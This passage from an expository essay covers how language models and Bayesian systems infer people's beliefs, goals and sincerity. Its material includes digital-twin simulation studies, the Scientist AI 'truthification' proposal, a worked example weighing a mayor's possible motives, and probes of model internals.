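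Assuming that people are more cooperative than they are seems especially risky. Someone who wants a robot to learn her goal may choose actions that make the goal obvious, or she may just do the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) found that a robot did worse if it wrongly assumed she was teaching it than if it wrongly assumed she wasn't. Even when people were trying to teach, a robot that assumed so did no better than one that didn't.

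Listeners can sometimes learn whether a speaker expects them to fill gaps from the context. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), people and language models followed instructions from two speakers, only one of whom expected this. People learned to read less into the other speaker's incomplete instructions, and a GPT model adapted in much the same way. A Claude model hardly distinguished between the speakers, and a Gemini model still treated instructions as unreliable after the speaker changed, which people rarely did.

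Neither speaker was trying to mislead anyone. Suppose Ana wants her dish to be a surprise, so she asks mainly for things she doesn't need. She now asks for sugar with probability 0.02 if the dish needs it and 0.4 if it doesn't. With the same eggs and the same request, the probability of an omelette rises from 4 to 95 per cent. A helper who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that she was misleading him like this would put the probability of pancakes at 79 per cent.

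That helper could learn more by watching. If Ana left the sugar untouched and poured the beaten eggs straight into a pan, he could conclude that the request had been a trick. A listener who had only her reports couldn't conclude this, however many she made. But the helper's conclusion depends on assuming that she cooks sensibly.

*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) says that the most limiting assumption in standard models of how listeners interpret speech is that speakers are cooperative, and it adds a setting for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive. *AutoToM* uses the rule that helpers tell the truth and hinderers don't. That is a reasonable first guess, but it would fail with a poker player who bluffs by telling the truth, or with Ana, who lies about the sugar because she wants her guests to enjoy the surprise.

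## Models of people learned from their writing

The programs that infer goals in mazes and kitchens use only a few remarks, but a language model can read hours of what a person has said about herself before predicting what she will say or do next. Research on simulated people shows that a model can predict someone's answers well while learning little about how she will act, so accurate predictions of her answers may not show that it has identified what she believes and wants.

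### A thousand interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an automated interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on subjects such as policing. To simulate each person, they gave a language model the whole transcript of that person's interview and told it to imitate them. The person and the simulation then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, filled in the same personality questionnaire and played the same economic games, in which the real people could win money.

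People don't always answer a question the same way twice, so the participants did everything again two weeks later. Their second set of survey answers matched 81 per cent of their first. The simulations matched 69 per cent, which made them 85 per cent as accurate as the participants. Random answers would have matched 27 per cent.

In a 2026 revision, the researchers repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also tried adding each person's answers to other survey questions.

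| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model given age, race, politics and similar facts | about 61% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

With the interview and the other answers, the model was 92 per cent as accurate on the survey as people were about themselves. But the two-hour interview didn't help it predict how a person would play the games, where predicting the average choice for every player would have given an error of 0.28.

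The interviews may not be entirely to blame. People were fairly inconsistent in the games, so even a perfect account of them could not have improved much on 0.28. The simulations also favoured the most profitable choices more than real players did, which would have made their predictions worse however much the interviews revealed. But the researchers also trained a smaller model on participants' own answers and choices, and its error in the games was 0.24 with the interviews and surveys and 0.25 with only basic facts about each person. The smaller model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and the values they express, without showing how these affect their conduct when money or reputation is at stake.

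The survey results don't have this problem, because there the model predicts words from other words. Suppose a stingy man thinks of himself as generous. He tells the interviewer about the presents he gives, and he ticks the box for "generous" twice, two weeks apart. A simulation that ticks the same box predicts both answers correctly, even though he is stingy.

The model could often answer survey questions without assessing whether people were right about themselves. In their interviews, people stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. When they replaced the full transcripts with bullet points, accuracy was 68.7 per cent,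 so the model relied mainly on the facts people gave and hardly at all on their wording.

### Twins that resemble everybody

Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025), people's answers to a questionnaire correlated at 0.46 with their twins' answers. If that is a correlation across people, the twins' answers accounted for about 21 per cent of the variance in people's answers. This is a moderate success, but twins may do better or worse on other questionnaires.

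A twin can also look accurate without reflecting anything about the individual. Suppose most people score between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale of sociability. A model that predicts 3.5 for everyone will seldom be wrong by more than half a point, but it can't tell who is more sociable than whom. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing, and reports that many of the models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answer. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

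A high correlation can also make a simulation of a person seem more accurate than it is. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, personality scores from simulations given only basic facts about people had a correlation of 0.73 with those people's actual scores. Yet the average error was 0.65 points, the same as predicting the average score for everyone. Simulations given the interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.86 and an average error of 0.47 points.

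A better test is whether the twin agrees more with the person or with a simulation that knows nothing about her. Peng and colleagues found that twins built from basic facts agreed more with the generic simulation, and Park's team confirmed this. Those twins matched the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the person only 61 per cent. Twins built from interviews and surveys did the reverse, matching the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent. So what people say about themselves carries a good deal of information specific to them, at least about what else they will say.

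### Treating a sentence as something someone said

A digital twin is built to predict what a person would say. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI that could be asked whether what a person said is true. They intend it to be non-agentic, meaning that it would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories about what caused the observed data, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability of an answer to any question.

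A model that learns to continue human text also learns to reproduce people's lies and mistakes. Telling it to "only make true statements" doesn't solve the problem, because people given that instruction sometimes still say false things, and a model that imitates them well should sometimes do the same.

The proposal starts from the fact that "someone wrote X" can be true even if X is false. The system would treat X as one possible hidden cause of the sentence and the writer's intentions as another. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, illustrates this with Ptolemy's false claim that the Sun goes round the Earth. It is still true that he wrote it. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would become more likely to repeat them, whereas this system should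 mainly learn more about the people who make them. *AI Safety* (2026) applies the same rule to a company that says its product is safe. The system records that the company said so and assesses the product's safety separately. A talk on the project, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, uses the term "truthification" for converting X into "someone wrote X", because every resulting statement is true.

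In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues store all text as claims, except for direct measurements, the output of computations and proven statements. The system stores each claim with its source, place and date. Whenever someone asserts X, the system must also consider whether X is true, even if no record in the data settles it. They expect this to work because one fact can explain what many people say. For example, if a chemical is poisonous, that explains a doctor's report, a warning label and a worried letter to a newspaper more simply than three unrelated explanations would.

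This argument is weaker for self-reports. Many people can test a chemical, but only one person can report her own motive from the inside, and others who mention it have often heard it from her. A thousand articles that repeat her account may therefore provide little more evidence than one. The rule also requires the system to consider whether a claim is true, but not whether the speaker believes it. The system can add the speaker's belief as another hidden cause, and would need to in order to tell confabulation from lying.

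The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion of text must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method, so we can't yet test how well such a system would interpret anyone. The paper doesn't promise that the system would reveal people's intentions, but it does point out that once we fix the data and the starting assumptions, an intention has a definite probability, even if nobody can ever observe the intention itself. With enough computing power, the system should get close to that probability, so it could be right about how unsure to be. Members of the public might not be able to ask it about intentions, though, because Fornasiere and colleagues suggest blocking their questions about how agents behave, to prevent misuse.

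### A mayor and a school road

Suppose a mayor closes the road outside a school to cars and says, "I'm doing this to protect the children." The closure is also popular with local residents, whose votes she needs. A latent agent model describes the hidden beliefs and goals that explain what a speaker says or does. At least three such models fit the mayor's statement.

| Model | What moves her | What she thinks moves her | Why she mentions the children |
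|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | The children's safety | The children's safety | It is her reason |
| Self-deceived | Votes | The children's safety | She believes it is her reason |
| Strategic | Votes | Votes | It sounds better than her reason |

Suppose an observer initially gives these models probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If each model gives her a 90 per cent chance of saying what she said, her statement doesn't change those probabilities. Further statements of the same kind won't change them either.

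An act could help show whether the mayor is sincere, self-deceived or strategic. Suppose she now turns down an identical scheme at a school in a district where she has no hope of winning votes. A sincere mayor might do this for lack of money, say with a probability of 20 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a self-deceived or strategic one. Later, journalists obtain her private messages to her closest adviser, and none mentions votes. We might expect that 90 per cent of the time from a sincere or self-deceived mayor and 30 per cent of the time from a strategic one.

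| Evidence so far | Sincere | Self-deceived | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her public statement | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| She also refuses the second scheme | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Her private messages also never mention votes | 25% | 61% | 14% |

The refusal counts against the sincere model because it is evidence about what motivates her, while the messages show what she thinks motivates her and so count against the strategic model. Because the messages are also text, they show that text can distinguish between the models if she wrote it for a different reader.

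But a more careful strategic mayor would never mention votes to anyone. Messages that never mention votes would then be just as likely from her as from a self-deceived mayor, so the odds between the two would stay at 3 to 2. Both want votes, and both talk about children in public and in private. If someone confronted the mayor with her record, a self-deceived mayor would protest, and a strategic one would know that she should protest too.

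A system that had read about thousands of other politicians could base its starting odds on those cases rather than choose them arbitrarily. Memoirs, court records and leaked letters sometimes reveal what a politician wanted. But they mostly expose politicians who were careless or later confessed, so they are a poor guide to how many careful deceivers there are.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there would be causal models their system couldn't tell apart. Their example is whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the other way round, which has no practical importance. In the mayor's case, the choice is between lying and self-deception, which does matter. If the two models always predict the same evidence, the system's answer depends on its prior, which is meant to favour shorter explanations. A difference in length would be an odd reason to call someone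 a liar, and it isn't obvious whether self-deception or careful lying takes longer to describe.

### Looking inside the model

A language model that has read the mayor's speeches may treat her as sincere without stating this. To find out, researchers can train a probe, a simple program designed to detect particular information in a model's internal activity as it processes text. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues used stories in which a character may not notice a change. Their probes could detect both what was true in the story and what the character believed. When the researchers altered the activity the probes identified, the models' performance on questions about beliefs changed sharply. This is good evidence that the models represented a character's beliefs separately from the facts, at least in short stories where it was clear what the character had seen.

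It is easy to confuse what a language model takes to be true with what it represents someone else as believing. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested methods for finding what a model takes to be true without labelled examples. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each passage, the methods could pick out Alice's opinion instead.

Even a reliable probe would show only how the model interprets the speaker. If it showed that the model represents the mayor as sincere, we would learn nothing new about her motives, because that representation comes from her speeches and from text about other people. A scan of the mayor's brain could in principle provide independent evidence. The probe would still be useful to anyone who relied on the model, since it could reveal that the model had simply accepted her account of her motives.

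The Scientist AI design has the system state its proposed hidden causes in ordinary language, so that a user could see whether it had considered that the mayor might be after votes. Bengio and colleagues concede that some of what the system has learned might never appear in these statements, so its stated account of her could differ from the one it uses to make predictions.

### When the ambiguity matters

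Being unsure which of the three models of the mayor is right does no harm when they all give the same prediction. If each model gives a 90 per cent chance that her next speech about the road will mention children, the overall chance is 90 per cent however probable we think each model is. A program can draft her press releases without determining why she closed the road.

Now suppose that engineers offer her a new type of crossing for another school. It would protect the children just as well as closing the road, but few voters would notice it. A sincere mayor would accept with a probability of 90 per cent, and the other two with a probability of 10. On the final figures in the table, the chance that she accepts is

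0.25 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.30

whereas someone who had heard only her public statement would put it at 50 per cent. The system doesn't have to choose one model to make this forecast, but it does have to keep all three in mind. If it assumed that she was sincere, it would say 90.

Simulations of real people also do worse when circumstances change. In five experiments, Park and colleagues varied something, such as whether a person had caused harm on purpose, and measured how much this changed people's responses. Simulations built from interviews and surveys exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. They were much better at predicting which effects would be larger, with a correlation of 0.92, though across only five experiments. A simulation can reproduce a person's opinions accurately and still greatly overstate how strongly she would react to something new.

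Forecasters can give a probability, but an assistant acting for the mayor has to choose what to do. If she is sincere, it should put the crossing at the top of her list. If she is strategic, she would rather it found another road to close. If she is self-deceived, it could serve either the votes that motivate her or the children she believes she is working for, and knowing that she is self-deceived doesn't settle which. The evidence may never distinguish the strategic model from the self-deceived one, yet they can call for different help. A strategic mayor would be glad if the assistant quietly dropped the crossing, but a self-deceived one who found out why it had done so might wish it had taken her at her word.
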